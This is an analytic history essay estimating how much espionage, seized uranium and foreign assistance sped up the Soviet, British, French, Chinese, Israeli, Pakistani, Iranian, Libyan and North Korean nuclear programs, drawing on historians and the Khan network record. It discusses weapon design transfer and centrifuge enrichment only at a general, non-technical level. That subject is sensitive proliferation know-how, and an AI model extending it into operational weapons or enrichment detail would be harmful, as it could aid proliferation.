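These faults probably delayed the bomb. Its designers had solved their last main problems by January 1949. A chemical plant delivered its first plutonium in February, another plant finished the bomb's plutonium parts at the beginning of August, and the test followed later that month. For the final seven months the project seems to have been waiting mostly for plutonium, and the reactor was out of action for two or three of those months.

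The Soviets took almost exactly as long as the Americans to get from their first reactor to their first test, even though they had a proven bomb design throughout and the Americans did not. If design work had been holding both countries up, the Soviets should have been noticeably faster. The similar times make more sense if both were waiting for plutonium, although postwar equipment shortages may also have slowed the Soviets, offsetting the time the design saved them.

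The Soviets had even more trouble enriching uranium. The government had also ordered a uranium bomb, due by December 1949. The engineers had the Smyth Report, 29 stolen reports on the main American enrichment method, and plant designs for Oak Ridge that, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, came from a spy named Russell McNutt. Construction of the enrichment plant began in December 1945, but when the engineers started its first sections in 1948, machines kept failing. Some of the German specialists visited and said they were astounded by the plant's scale, but they could suggest nothing. Beria gave the managers three months to make it work and told them to prepare for prison if they failed.

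The Soviet engineers eventually needed a second plant, which used another method, to enrich the uranium far enough for a bomb, and by Holloway's account they had no suitable uranium until 1951. The stolen papers had helped them decide what to build, but the engineers had to work out for themselves how to make machines that kept running. The delay did not affect the first test, because that bomb used plutonium.

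### Copying the bomb

The spies helped most with the design of the bomb itself, on which the Smyth Report was no help. The Soviets first heard in March 1945 of the technique the Americans would use for plutonium. Fuchs supplied a detailed description in June, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. The detailed plan went to Beria in October, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. Getting the design from two spies made the project's leaders more confident that it was genuine.

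Accounts differ on how complete the stolen information was. Shamberg writes that the designers had data on the nuclear charge but nothing on how to detonate it, whereas Ord lists information on the explosive parts from both Fuchs and Greenglass. If Shamberg is right, Khariton's team had to invent more than the word "copy" suggests.

The copying was slow in any case. The government created a weapons laboratory under Khariton in April 1946, in a remote monastery town with few usable buildings, and its research groups began work only in the spring of 1947. The laboratory was supposed to have experimental bombs ready by September of that year. In February 1948 the government admitted that the laboratory had missed its deadlines because of unforeseen difficulties, and set a new one of 1 March 1949. The test came 46 months after Beria received the plan in October 1945. The Americans had tested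 this design 12 months after switching to it in July 1944, although they had been considering the idea for some time before the switch.

The Soviets took four times as long partly because they started with less, so the comparison doesn't show that copying the bomb was four times as hard as inventing it. In July 1944 the Americans already had a working laboratory and some of the best people in the world for the problem. The Soviets had to build a laboratory first and then check everything the spies had sent. They also had no plutonium to put in a bomb before 1949, so finishing the design in 1947 would not have given them a bomb any sooner.

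According to several Russian publications that Shamberg mentions, the American design saved Soviet scientists a year of work. It may have brought the test forward by less than a year, because the test also required plutonium parts, which were not finished until August 1949. The design was essentially finished that January. If it had taken another year, it would have been finished in January 1950, five months after the plutonium parts. The American design could therefore have brought the test forward by five months to a year. The range is wide because the designers spent January to August 1949 on tests, and it is unclear how much of that time they needed.

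On the same assumptions, the German uranium saved at least as much time as the stolen design. If the production reactor had started a year later without it, the plutonium parts would not have been ready until about August 1950. Designers working without the stolen design would have finished by January 1950, or by August at the latest if they needed seven months of tests, so they would not have delayed the bomb. The stolen design therefore saved time only because the Soviets had also seized the uranium.

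All this depends on two round figures of a year, both given without any calculation. It also leaves out the wartime reports. In May 1945 Kurchatov knew that he could make plutonium from natural uranium, so 100 tons of it was what he needed. If he had still believed that a reactor required enriched uranium, the find would have been less useful until he learned otherwise.

The dispute over credit in Russia has mostly been about the bomb design. In the 1990s some retired intelligence officers claimed that they, not the physicists, were the true fathers of the Soviet bomb. Their former service, the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service, said in May 1994 that the bomb was primarily the work of Soviet science and industry, and that intelligence had played "a subsidiary part". This is more convincing from an intelligence service than from a physicist, though officials may also have wanted to flatter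 Russian science.

Mark Kramer, the director of Cold War studies at Harvard, believes that the scientists have understated how much spies helped them. The Moscow Times reported him as saying that spies pointed them in the right direction and away from false leads. The events of 1943 support him, since Kurchatov's colleagues had ruled out the kind of reactor that they later built. His argument is weaker for the bomb design, where the help was greater but the program may have had months to spare.

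### The Soviet Union's own design

Khariton's laboratory was developing its own bomb while it copied the American one. Experiments began in the spring of 1948, and a 1949 report by four of the physicists gave calculations and results that supported the design. The Soviet Union's second atomic test, in 1951, used this design. The bomb weighed little more than half as much as the copy and was twice as powerful. If Soviet scientists could not have built a bomb of their own design before 1951, the stolen design saved between 16 and 28 months, depending on the month of the 1951 test.

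The Soviet scientists could probably have finished their own design sooner. Khariton and his colleague Yuri Smirnov later wrote that they had to slow down work on it when they decided to copy the American bomb. If they had begun in the spring of 1947, when the laboratory opened, and taken as long as they did, they would have been ready in 1950, and with everyone working on it they might have been ready earlier. They were also trying to build a better bomb than the American one, and could have settled for less if they had simply needed a bomb.

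A shortage of material may also help explain the date. Shamberg writes that the 1951 bomb used highly enriched uranium. If so, faster design work could not have made it ready much earlier, because the enrichment plants were late.

On the other hand, the designers had learned a great deal from the copy by 1951. They had spent years checking the stolen design by experiment, their suppliers had practiced making the parts, and they had seen a bomb explode. A team with no American design would have had to do all this for the first time, without knowing whether its approach would work, and its first test might have failed. That would put an uncopied bomb later than 1951. There is no good way to weigh these effects against each other. A first bomb of Soviet design in 1950 or 1951 seems plausible, since plutonium was available from August 1949. This is slightly earlier than Holloway's estimate for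 a program without any intelligence about the American bomb.

### The hydrogen bomb

Fuchs's material on the early American hydrogen bomb, which Los Alamos called the Super, described a design that did not work. The Soviet hydrogen bomb program therefore gives some indication of what the same scientists could do without a working design from spies.

Information about the Super began to reach Moscow in 1945, but the general idea was not much of a secret. That autumn the physicist Yakov Frenkel sent Kurchatov a memo proposing that an atomic bomb could release energy from lighter elements. According to Atomic Archive, Frenkel did not know that Kurchatov was already receiving reports of American work on the subject. On 19 October *The Times* of London reported a speech by Oliphant, who had earlier carried the British results to America. He said a bomb could be made a hundred times more powerful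 than those dropped on Japan.

A group under Zeldovich started theoretical work in June 1946. The Soviet version of the Super became known as the "tube". Fuchs sent further material in 1948, and Beria ordered Kurchatov and Boris Vannikov, the project's chief administrator, to assess it. They found it encouraging and used it to propose a full program.

In June 1948 the government set up another group under the physicist Igor Tamm, and Kurchatov asked Tamm to check Zeldovich's calculations. Within a couple of months Sakharov, a junior member of Tamm's group, came up with his own design, which he called the "layer cake". It yielded about 400 kilotons when tested on 12 August 1953, some 20 times the yield of the first Soviet atomic bomb.

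The tube never worked. *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (Holloway, 1996) describes archival research by German Goncharov, a Russian weapons scientist with access to documents closed to foreigners. Goncharov found that Soviet scientists worked on the tube until early 1954 and came up with another approach only when the tube was clearly hopeless. The new approach was like the one that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found in the United States in the spring of 1951. Soviet scientists tested it in November 1955, with a yield of 1.6 megatons. Goncharov also concluded that the layer cake was an original Soviet design, although it resembled an earlier idea of Teller's, and that Soviet designers had learned nothing of interest from the American test of November 1952.

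American physicists were arguing about the value of Fuchs's information long before any of this came out. In May 1952 Bethe wrote to the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission that every important point of the early American program had proved wrong by 1950. He argued that a Soviet program that started from the same ideas must have failed in the same way. Teller replied that the Soviets might well be ahead, because they could have reached a working design by modifying the early ideas. He also feared that Fuchs had given them a principle that later became central to the American bomb.

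The documents support Bethe on the main point, since Fuchs's information did not lead to a workable design. But Teller was right to suspect that Fuchs had passed on the principle, though Fuchs later denied this to the FBI. The Soviet scientists did not see the principle's importance, and neither did Teller and Ulam until about March 1951. A recipient may therefore have the right idea for years without benefiting from it, if it arrives as one detail of a plan that does not work.

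It is harder to say whether the tube held the Soviets back. Zeldovich's group spent years on it, and the successful approach came only after they had abandoned it. But the Americans had also spent years on the same wrong idea with nobody to mislead them, so Soviet scientists might have pursued it even without Fuchs. Once they had the right idea, both countries moved at about the same speed. The Americans took 20 months, from March 1951 to November 1952, and the Soviets took a little under two years, from early 1954 to November 1955.

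The Soviets were thus three years behind the Americans with this type of bomb, for which they had no working design to copy, and four years behind with the atomic bomb, for which they had one. This doesn't mean that the stolen atomic design was useless, because by the 1950s the Soviets had reactors, uranium and an experienced weapons laboratory, all of which they had lacked in 1945. The size of the hydrogen bomb gap also depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The layer cake came only nine months after the American test, but Ord notes that it got most of its power from fission, the process used in atomic bombs, and that the 1955 test was the first Soviet test of a "true" fusion bomb.

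Fuchs's information may have been most useful as a warning. Holloway writes, based on Goncharov's evidence, that American intelligence material first aroused Soviet interest in the hydrogen bomb. If the Soviets had waited for a public signal, such as President Truman's decision in January 1950 to go ahead with the weapon, Tamm's group would have started 19 months later, and the layer cake might have been ready in early 1955 instead of August 1953.

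Nineteen months is probably an upper limit, because Frenkel's memo and Oliphant's speech suggest that the Soviets would have taken up the idea on their own before 1950. But even if the papers saved only a third of that time, they saved more than the five months that the stolen atomic design may have saved, although the bomb they described could not work.

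## Britain, France, China and Israel compared

Other programs got different kinds of help. Britain had scientists who had worked on the first bombs at Los Alamos. China had Soviet plants and teachers. France supplied Israel with a reactor, a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium and, by Kroenig's account, a weapon design. France itself had comparatively little help. If some kinds of transfer save much more time than others, the difference might show in how long these programs took.

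The table below measures elapsed time from the political decision that writers most often use as the starting point, except for Israel, where it starts from the first year of French help. Dates in brackets are plausible alternatives, and the last column gives the elapsed time for each date in the same order.

| Program | What it received | Start date (rival dates) | First test or weapon | Elapsed years |
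|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Stolen papers, including a bomb design | August 1945 (early 1943) | August 1949 | 4.0 (6.5) |
| France | Little, apart from scientists with wartime experience in Canada | December 1954 (October 1945, April 1958) | February 1960 | 5.2 (14.3, 1.8) |
| Britain | Its own scientists, back from Los Alamos | January 1947 (December 1945) | October 1952 | 5.8 (6.8) |
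| Israel | Reactor, reprocessing plant, training, probably a design | 1958 (1952, 1959) | about 1967 | 9 (15, 8) |
| China | Plant components, training, lectures on bomb design | January 1955 (July 1959) | October 1964 | 9.8 (5.3) |

Measured by the main dates, China and Israel, which each received plants from a friendly government, took the longest, and France, which had the least help, was second fastest. This is weak evidence that receiving plants slows a program down, because China and Israel started with much less industry than France and the order depends heavily on when the count begins.

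### When a program starts and finishes

France set up a civilian atomic energy commission in October 1945. In December 1954 ministers under Pierre Mendès France approved preparatory work on a bomb, though historians disagree about how firm that decision was. A later prime minister, Félix Gaillard, formally ordered a test in April 1958. Depending on which date counts as the start, the program took 14.3, 5.2 or 1.8 years to reach its first test. The shortest figure leaves out most of the work, because France had started up its first plutonium-producing reactor in January 1956.

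With the earliest start dates in the table, the order is the Soviet Union, Britain, China, France, Israel. With the latest start dates, it is France, the Soviet Union, China, Britain, Israel. France moves from fourth to first, while the Soviet Union stays ahead of Britain in both cases.

China's later start date is also flawed, because it leaves out the several years Soviet engineers had already spent designing and equipping Chinese plants. The date is July 1959, when Premier Zhou Enlai told the heads of the nuclear ministry that China would "start from the very beginning" after the Soviet Union had gone back on a promise of weapon data. By that count, the Chinese program was faster than the British one.

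The finishing dates are not fully comparable either. Four of the programs finished with an explosion, but Israel has never acknowledged a test, and its date is an estimate of when it first assembled a weapon. Kroenig admits that dating such cases takes "some guesswork". Using assembly instead of the first test can change a program's finishing date by years. By his account, Pakistan assembled a weapon in 1990 and first tested one in 1998.

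### Why Britain was slower than the Soviet Union

Britain took 69 months from its decision to its test, and the Soviet Union took 48, even though Britain seems to have had the better start. The American law of 1946 ended official cooperation, but British scientists could still use what they remembered. William Penney, who led the British design work, had been at Los Alamos, and so had several of his colleagues. Fuchs also joined the British program's laboratory at Harwell in 1946 and advised Penney's team before his arrest in 1950. The Soviet Union had only his papers and his answers to questions.

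The Soviet Union took 34 months to start its first production reactor, which made plutonium, and another 14 to test a bomb. Britain took 45 months to start its own, at Windscale in October 1950, and another 24 to test a bomb. Britain was therefore 21 months slower, and 11 of those months came before its reactor started. If Britain's program is counted from December 1945, when the government decided to build such a reactor, it was 34 months slower, and 24 of those months came before the reactor started.

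The British veterans of Los Alamos knew much more about using plutonium in a bomb than about producing it in quantity, because Groves had kept British scientists out of the plutonium plants at Hanford. Some of them had worked on reactors in Canada, but none had run anything on the scale that Britain now needed.

The wait for plutonium probably also delayed the British in the last two years before their test. Windscale produced its first plutonium metal in early 1952, about half a year before the test, when Penney's team had already been working on the design for more than four years. Khariton's designers had also been waiting for plutonium in 1949. If Penney's team was waiting too, perfect knowledge of the American design might have saved the British only a few months.

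Money probably doesn't explain why Britain took longer than the Soviet Union to build its reactor. Britain was close to bankruptcy after the war, but the Soviet Union was poorer still. Uranium supply doesn't explain it either, since the Soviet Union was the one with a shortage.

The best explanation is probably that the Soviet program had higher priority, which brought it more labour. Beria could call on every ministry and on prison labour. Clement Attlee's government kept its decision to build a bomb from most of its ministers, and its engineers had to compete with housing and export industries for steel and building workers. Britain put Penney in charge of designing the bomb only in May 1947, four months after deciding to build one. The Soviet program had far more workers, but there is no good way to estimate how many months a few thousand more builders would have saved at Windscale.

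France's program is weak evidence that the British veterans of Los Alamos saved time. France had scientists who knew something about reactors and plutonium chemistry, but none who had designed a bomb at Los Alamos. It took 49 months to go from its first plutonium-producing reactor to its first test, twice as long as Britain. But that reactor was small, and the plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel did not open until 1958, the year Gaillard ordered the test. France may have taken longer because its designers lacked material or political backing, rather than experience.

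### What Soviet help had built in China by 1960

China's case is more informative because the help stopped partway through, and records show roughly how far each part of the work had got. The first offers came from Soviet scientists and officials who wanted to be generous. *Reconsidering “Eternal Brotherhood”* (Ichikawa, 2019) describes an April 1954 letter in which Kurchatov and the minister in charge of the Soviet nuclear industry proposed sending China a research reactor and a particle accelerator. The Chinese leadership decided to build a bomb nine months later.

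China and the Soviet Union signed six nuclear agreements between 1954 and 1958, according to *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012). The early ones covered uranium prospecting, research equipment and training, and Soviet teachers avoided anything to do with weapons. In October 1957 the Soviet Union went much further, promising enrichment equipment, the uranium compound needed to start it up, and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints. Shen and Xia argue that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was repaying Mao Zedong for supporting him against his rivals in Moscow.

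Soviet specialists went to China and helped choose sites, install equipment and train operators. A Chinese vice minister put their number at more than 1,000, while Russian sources give 640. In the summer of 1958, a group of Soviet weapon designers lectured there for about six weeks, but Moscow allowed each designer to discuss only the part of the 1951 Soviet bomb he had been responsible for.

Such limits made experts on site less useful, since a specialist may have all the tacit knowledge a recipient lacks and still pass on very little of it. Some advisers received no instructions about what they could disclose, and were so afraid of revealing secrets that they told the Chinese only what had already appeared in newspapers.

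The teaching model never arrived. According to one Russian account, it sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet party leadership wrote that it was suspending delivery. The leadership argued that this would do no harm, because China would need at least two years to produce fissile material and would have no use for the weapon data until then.

Events largely supported this belief, though it was also convenient for the Soviet leadership. China did not begin producing highly enriched uranium until January 1964, more than four years after the letter. Its weapon designers began exploring the atomic bomb in early 1960, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), so they had almost four years to work before they had any uranium to use. The test came nine months after production began. Some of that time must have gone into producing enough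 uranium and making the parts, so the model would probably have brought the test forward by much less than nine months.

Losing the specialists was more serious. Khrushchev recalled them in the summer of 1960, and by 23 August the last of those in the nuclear industry had left, taking important blueprints with them. Shen and Xia report that by September the two countries had completed only 9 of the 30 industrial projects the Soviet Union had promised to help build. Design work was finished or nearly finished on 16. Another 9 shut down entirely for lack of Soviet equipment and materials.

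| Step | Position when Soviet help ended | What China did alone |
|---|---|---|
| Research reactor and cyclotron | Running since 1958 | |
| Enrichment plant at Lanzhou | "Basically completed" | Finished it and produced bomb material from January 1964 |
| Plutonium production reactor | Foundations only | Built it and produced plutonium from 1966 |
| Reprocessing plant | No decision to build | Designed and built it |
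| Bomb design | Lectures given, model and blueprints withheld | Designed and tested the bomb |

The account of how far along the three production plants were comes from the official Chinese history of the industry, which Ichikawa quotes. Its editors had good reason to play down Soviet help, so their description of Lanzhou as basically complete is fairly good evidence that it was. In April 1960 China prioritized enriched uranium over plutonium, mainly because the plutonium site was so far behind. The order in which the plants were built therefore probably determined which kind of bomb China tested first.

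Even so, the Lanzhou plant took 41 months after the Soviet withdrawal to produce uranium for a bomb. Five of the specialists who left in July 1960 had been in charge of installing its equipment. Chinese engineers also had to make the uranium compound that the plant enriched. Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng, two Chinese scholars whom Shen and Xia cite, argue that the Soviet Union had supplied advanced technology for the research reactor but not for enrichment.

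A nearly finished plant can therefore still be years from working if the people who know it leave. But the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward also affected the program's staff in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the 41 months was due to the departures.

### How much time Soviet help saved China

Historians have produced few estimates for China. The only large figure comes from Soviet leaders and scientists, who repeatedly claimed to have shortened the Chinese program by at least 15 years, according to *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal. If they were right, China would have tested its first bomb in late 1979 or later without their help, almost 25 years after deciding to build one. The help would have saved about 60 percent of that time, well above even the highest estimate of what spying saved the Soviet Union.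 The article gives no calculation behind the claim, and the people who made it were crediting themselves.

The article rejects the figure and concludes that China did not depend on Soviet help, citing Liu and Liu's finding that China was still on course to test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviets had left. But this shows only that China could manage without further help. By then it already had a nearly complete enrichment plant, a research reactor and Soviet-trained engineers, so the earlier help could still have saved it several years.

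Shen and Xia come to the opposite conclusion, that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six agreements. This is easier to believe, given how much of the Lanzhou plant came from the Soviet Union. But they do not say how much later the test would have happened, so their claim is consistent with a delay of either two years or fifteen.

The plans of China's leaders are not a reliable basis for estimating how much time Soviet help saved. In June 1958, while the Soviets were helping, Mao thought ten years would be enough to make nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. In July 1959, after the Soviets refused to supply the teaching model, Zhou allowed eight years for an atomic bomb. If these were serious forecasts, they would imply that losing the model made the bomb arrive a year sooner, in 1967 rather than 1968. The nuclear ministry's version of Zhou's plan was to master the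 technology in five years and have bombs in stock in eight, and China tested its first bomb after a little more than five.

It is easier to set an upper limit on the delay caused by the break. The Soviet letter of June 1959 implied that China might have fissile material in mid-1961 at the earliest. In 1964, China tested a bomb nine months after obtaining fissile material, and the same interval would have put the test in the spring of 1962. On these assumptions, the break delayed the bomb by at most about two and a half years. The actual delay was probably shorter, since nuclear plants in every country tended to run late and the famine would have happened anyway. Shen and Xia also think the break may have strengthened Mao's determination to have a bomb, which could have made up some of the lost time.

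### Israel and the choice of who gets help

Israel received the most complete help of these programs. Kroenig writes that in 1958 the Israeli program consisted of an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, trained Israeli scientists, gave Israel a weapon design and let Israelis observe French nuclear tests. He dates the French help to 1958–65 in one place and 1959–65 in another.

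Israel's program took eight or nine years, which is long given how much help it had, but France could not have given Israel a tested design before February 1960, and the plants took years to build. Dimona's reactor started sometime between 1962 and 1964, and Israel could not have made its own plutonium before then, however good its design was. It is more useful to compare Israel's program with one in which it had to build Dimona by itself. Israel had about two million people and no experience of large reactors, so French help may have made the difference between having a bomb and not having one. That would be a much larger effect than saving a few years, but we can't tell from the elapsed time whether French help had that effect.

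Kroenig compares Israel with Egypt, which asked the Soviet Union and then China for help in the 1960s. Both refused, and Egypt has never built a bomb. But Israel and Egypt also differed in other ways, which weakens the comparison. Kroenig's list of recipients also includes Egypt, which got French help with reprocessing from 1980 and still did not build a bomb.

Kroenig (2010) argues in *Exporting the Bomb* that governments are more likely to give a country nuclear help when they could not invade it, when they share an enemy with it, and when they don't depend on a superpower for protection. France and Israel, for example, shared an enemy in Egypt. A country with a dangerous enemy has a strong reason to build a bomb quickly even without help, so a simple comparison of helped and unhelped programs may credit the supplier for speed that came from the recipient's own urgency.

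Suppliers may also prefer recipients who can use what they get. In the 1954 letter that Ichikawa describes, Kurchatov and the minister admitted that Chinese nuclear physics was at a low level but listed several excellent physicists, including former students of the quantum physics founders Wolfgang Pauli and Max Born. They were judging China's ability to use help before they offered any. If suppliers choose the most capable recipients, their help will look more effective than it is.

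The bias can also run the other way. Britain and France had strong industries and needed less help, so comparing them with China and Israel makes help look useless or even harmful. Later programs also had more published research to draw on, because governments released a great deal of reactor research at a conference in Geneva in 1955, after Britain had built its first bomb but before the other three countries had built theirs.

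Five programs are too few to separate the effect of help from the effects of industry, priority, uranium supply and starting year. All five also succeeded, whereas Taiwan and Brazil, which are on Kroenig's list of recipients too, have never built a bomb.

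## Centrifuge programs that began from copied designs

China and Israel received different things from different suppliers, so their results are hard to compare. Centrifuge programs are easier to compare, because closely related designs reached Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea within about 25 years. An enrichment centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly lighter uranium a bomb needs separates from the rest. One machine separates very little, so a plant connects many in a chain called a cascade.

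The designs came from Urenco, an enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked on its Dutch side, took them to Pakistan in the mid-1970s. He later built a network of middlemen and workshops, first to supply Pakistan and then to sell to other governments.

| Recipient | What arrived, and when | First clear result | Years between |
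|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Drawings and supplier lists, by 1976 | Weapon-grade uranium, early 1980s | about 6 |
| Iran | Drawings and a few machines, 1987; many more parts, mid-1990s | Low-enriched uranium from a cascade, April 2006 | 19, or about 11 |
| Libya | First complete machines, 1997 | None when the program ended in 2003 | more than 6 |
| North Korea | Designs, machines and parts, 1990s | Machines of its own manufacture, probably by 2009 | about 10 or more |

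Many of the dates for Iran and Libya come from what the two governments told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. Both governments had hidden their programs for years, and Iran changed its account more than once. Iran's early dates are therefore less reliable than its later ones, which are for events that inspectors saw themselves.

### Pakistan's six years

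Khan had worked for Urenco for four years, according to the Nuclear Museum, when he took charge of a new laboratory at Kahuta in 1976. He brought drawings and the names of Urenco's parts suppliers. Within a few years Pakistan had bought what it needed from foreign companies, most of which could claim their goods had civilian uses. Khan later said his laboratory first enriched a little uranium in April 1978. It was probably making weapon-grade uranium by the early 1980s, about six years after it opened.

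Pakistan was slow compared with countries that developed a simpler kind of centrifuge by themselves. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has studied centrifuge programs in twenty countries, estimated in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that Pakistan took six years to develop its machine, while those countries took two on average. By his figures, Pakistan would have had a working machine four years sooner if it had ignored the stolen drawings and developed the simpler kind at the average pace.

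Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, thinks this is roughly what happened. Montgomery writes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Urenco had given up on the design before Khan stole it. The drawings were incomplete and partly wrong, and they left out the reasons for the designers' choices. Pakistan dropped its plan to build a simpler machine of its own in favor of Khan's more complicated one, and then had to redo the rest of its enrichment plans.

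The four-year loss is probably an overestimate, though. Kemp's average includes countries with more industry than Pakistan had, and they might have been quicker with any design. Each of Khan's centrifuges also did more work than a simple one, so Pakistan needed fewer, and it may have recovered some of the lost development time when building the plant. The supplier lists would have been useful whichever machine Pakistan chose. Mansoor Ahmed, the historian whose work Montgomery cites on the flaws in the drawings, accepts that Pakistani engineers gained confidence from Khan's information and learned from it what to buy.

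Pakistan's program looks fast compared with American forecasts from the 1960s. The National Security Archive (2012) published two studies in which the Union Carbide Nuclear Company, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated how long different kinds of country would need to produce weapon-grade uranium with centrifuges. The second study gave separate figures for countries with some technical knowledge of American work and countries with none, so the difference between them is a direct estimate of how much time transferred information would save.

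| Type of country | Years needed, 1960 study | Years without knowledge of American work, 1964 study | Years with it, 1964 study | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as Sweden | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 years (38%) |
| Intermediate, such as Brazil | 6.5 | 9 | 7 | 2 years (22%) |
| Non-industrial, such as Egypt | 8, with foreign help | Could not do it | 9, with advisers and imported equipment | From never to 9 years |

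Pakistan in 1976 was somewhere between the second and third rows. If it belonged in the second, it finished three years sooner than the forecast for a country with no outside knowledge and one year sooner than the forecast for a country with some. The forecasters expected knowledge to save the most time in countries that already had strong industry, as the idea of absorptive capacity predicts. In the weakest countries, they expected help to determine whether the program succeeded at all.

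These were still forecasts. Nine years was probably too long for an unaided Pakistan, because by the mid-1970s the machine tools and published research that a centrifuge program needs had become much easier to get. Kemp's two years was probably too short. Based on these two comparisons, the copied designs could have done anything from delaying Pakistan by four years to saving it three.

China's help makes it even harder to say how much Khan's drawings contributed to the bomb itself. China gave Pakistan a bomb design, help with enrichment and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons, according to the Carnegie think tank's summary of a discussion with Kroenig and David Albright, an analyst who tracks nuclear smuggling. Khan dated the uranium shipment to 1982. If he was right, it arrived at about the time his laboratory learned to make highly enriched uranium, so the shipment saved Pakistan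 only the wait for the plant to produce enough.

Pakistan was in no hurry after that, if Kroenig is right that it assembled its first weapon only in 1990. Its first test came less than three weeks after India's tests of May 1998, so the date depended on politics. For much of the 1980s, American aid was conditional on Pakistan not having a bomb, which gave the government a reason to stop just short of building one. Most of the 22 years between Khan's theft and the first test had nothing to do with how hard the drawings were to use.

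### Iran's nineteen years

Iran was the network's first big customer. According to Carnegie, Khan offered Iran 2,000 of Pakistan's first-generation machines in 1987, but Iran bought only a few. It also received drawings. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* reported that Iran received the components for roughly 500 machines in the mid-1990s. Iran told the IAEA that it first tested centrifuges with uranium in 1999. Its program stayed largely secret until 2002. Iran first enriched uranium in a cascade in April 2006, and by late 2007 it was running about 3,000 machines.

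Politics explains part of the nineteen years. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, and it started again in early 2006. The agreements delayed the program by a little over two years at most, and actually by less, because Iran kept making parts for some of that time. Stuxnet, the computer virus that damaged Iranian centrifuges, struck only after 2006, so it did not delay the first cascade.

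Procurement problems and low priority probably explain most of Iran's slow progress in the first seven or eight years. Iran was at war with Iraq until August 1988, and it had drawings but hardly any machines until the second delivery. A government in a hurry would presumably have bought more of the 2,000 machines on offer.

For about eight years, from the mid-1990s to the suspension in 2003, Iran had both designs and parts but no working cascade. Some of the trouble was with technique. The unwritten workshop habit that Carrigan described delayed Iran by weeks rather than years, but there may have been dozens of problems of that size. Montgomery adds that the network had sold Iran used and broken parts for a weak machine, without any quality control. Bad parts and missing skill made each other worse, because when a machine failed, the Iranians had to work out whether the part, the drawing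 or their own assembly was at fault, and they could hardly take the problem to the manufacturer.

Iranian engineers learned enough to see that they had bought a poor design, but developing a better one evidently took more skill. By Montgomery's account, they could not test a machine of a new design until 2009, 22 years after the first purchase.

This evidence doesn't prove that Khan's network slowed Iran down, because nobody knows how Iran would have done alone. Iran told the IAEA that it had decided in 1985 to work on centrifuges, two years before its first purchase. If it could have developed a simple machine in Kemp's two years, the purchases delayed it a great deal. But they may have saved some time, even though the work took nineteen years, if Iran would have struggled with any machine.

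### Libya's unopened boxes

Libya's program achieved the least, although it bought the most. According to Carnegie, Khan sold Libya a plant of 6,000 centrifuges, a factory for making more and a nuclear weapon design. Other accounts put the order at 10,000 machines. Libya told the IAEA that it received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for another 200 in 1997, and that it first got one to run properly in October 2000. It had connected only nine by 2002. It had not enriched any uranium when it gave up the program in December 2003.

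The comparison with Pakistan, which succeeded in six years, is unfair in one respect because Libya's government abandoned its program after six. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya. They followed one consignment from the factory to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and had it stopped in October 2003. Much of what Libya had paid for never arrived, so we can't tell how its engineers would have managed with the full order.

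But Libya also seems to have lacked the skill to use the equipment that did arrive. It took three years to get a single ready-made machine running, which is slow, and no seizure at sea caused that delay. Khan later said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". He had reason to play down the damage his sales had done, but what inspectors found in Libya fits his description.

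Montgomery suggests that Libya may also have lacked a strong motive, since its leaders may have wanted the program partly as a bargaining chip. That would explain why so much equipment stayed in its packing. It would also make Libya weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because a program without committed leaders will do badly even with good engineers.

### North Korea, and why its centrifuges did not hasten its first bomb

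North Korea based its program on Pakistan's second-generation centrifuge, which was superior to the one Iran had started with, and moved quickly to making the parts itself. Montgomery thinks it was probably doing so by 2009. In November 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant with what it said were 2,000 working centrifuges. The same network supplied North Korea, Iran and Libya, so the difference in results must come largely from the choice of machine and from the recipients.

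North Korea had already tested its first bomb in October 2006, however, using plutonium from a reactor, so the network did not bring the first test forward. The centrifuges did give North Korea a second source of fissile material, which has probably made its stockpile larger.

### Small teams with simple machines

Everyone found the centrifuge difficult at first. The Manhattan Project gave up on it because the machines kept breaking down, and a German who had been a prisoner in the Soviet Union later recalled a colleague there doubting that it would ever work on an industrial scale. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist who also worked there as a prisoner, helped develop a much simpler machine that ran reliably. American officials learned of him after his release and flew him to Washington in 1957. The next year they hired him to build the machine again at the University of Virginia, and he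 had done so by 1960 with a small laboratory.

Union Carbide then took up the Soviet design. By Kemp's account, as the National Security Archive reports it, a team of no more than 15 people learned to make every component, overcame the technical difficulties and ran a cascade efficiently, all within 15 months. Kemp's 2012 article *The End of Manhattan* describes how Zippe's machine spread. In *Zippe's Centrifuges*, Wellerstein (2012) called the article the best account he had read of how an abandoned wartime method became a leading proliferation worry, but noted that Kemp was a friend.

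In a 2014 study, Kemp examined whether other countries could do the same. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the study covered the history of 21 centrifuge programs and drew on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Peter Jenkins, a former British diplomat who reviewed the study, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty countries built enrichment facilities without outside help. Some of the teams were very small. Australia began with two engineers in the 1960s and had three to six researchers for the first three years. Brazil began with perhaps 10 to 20 people.

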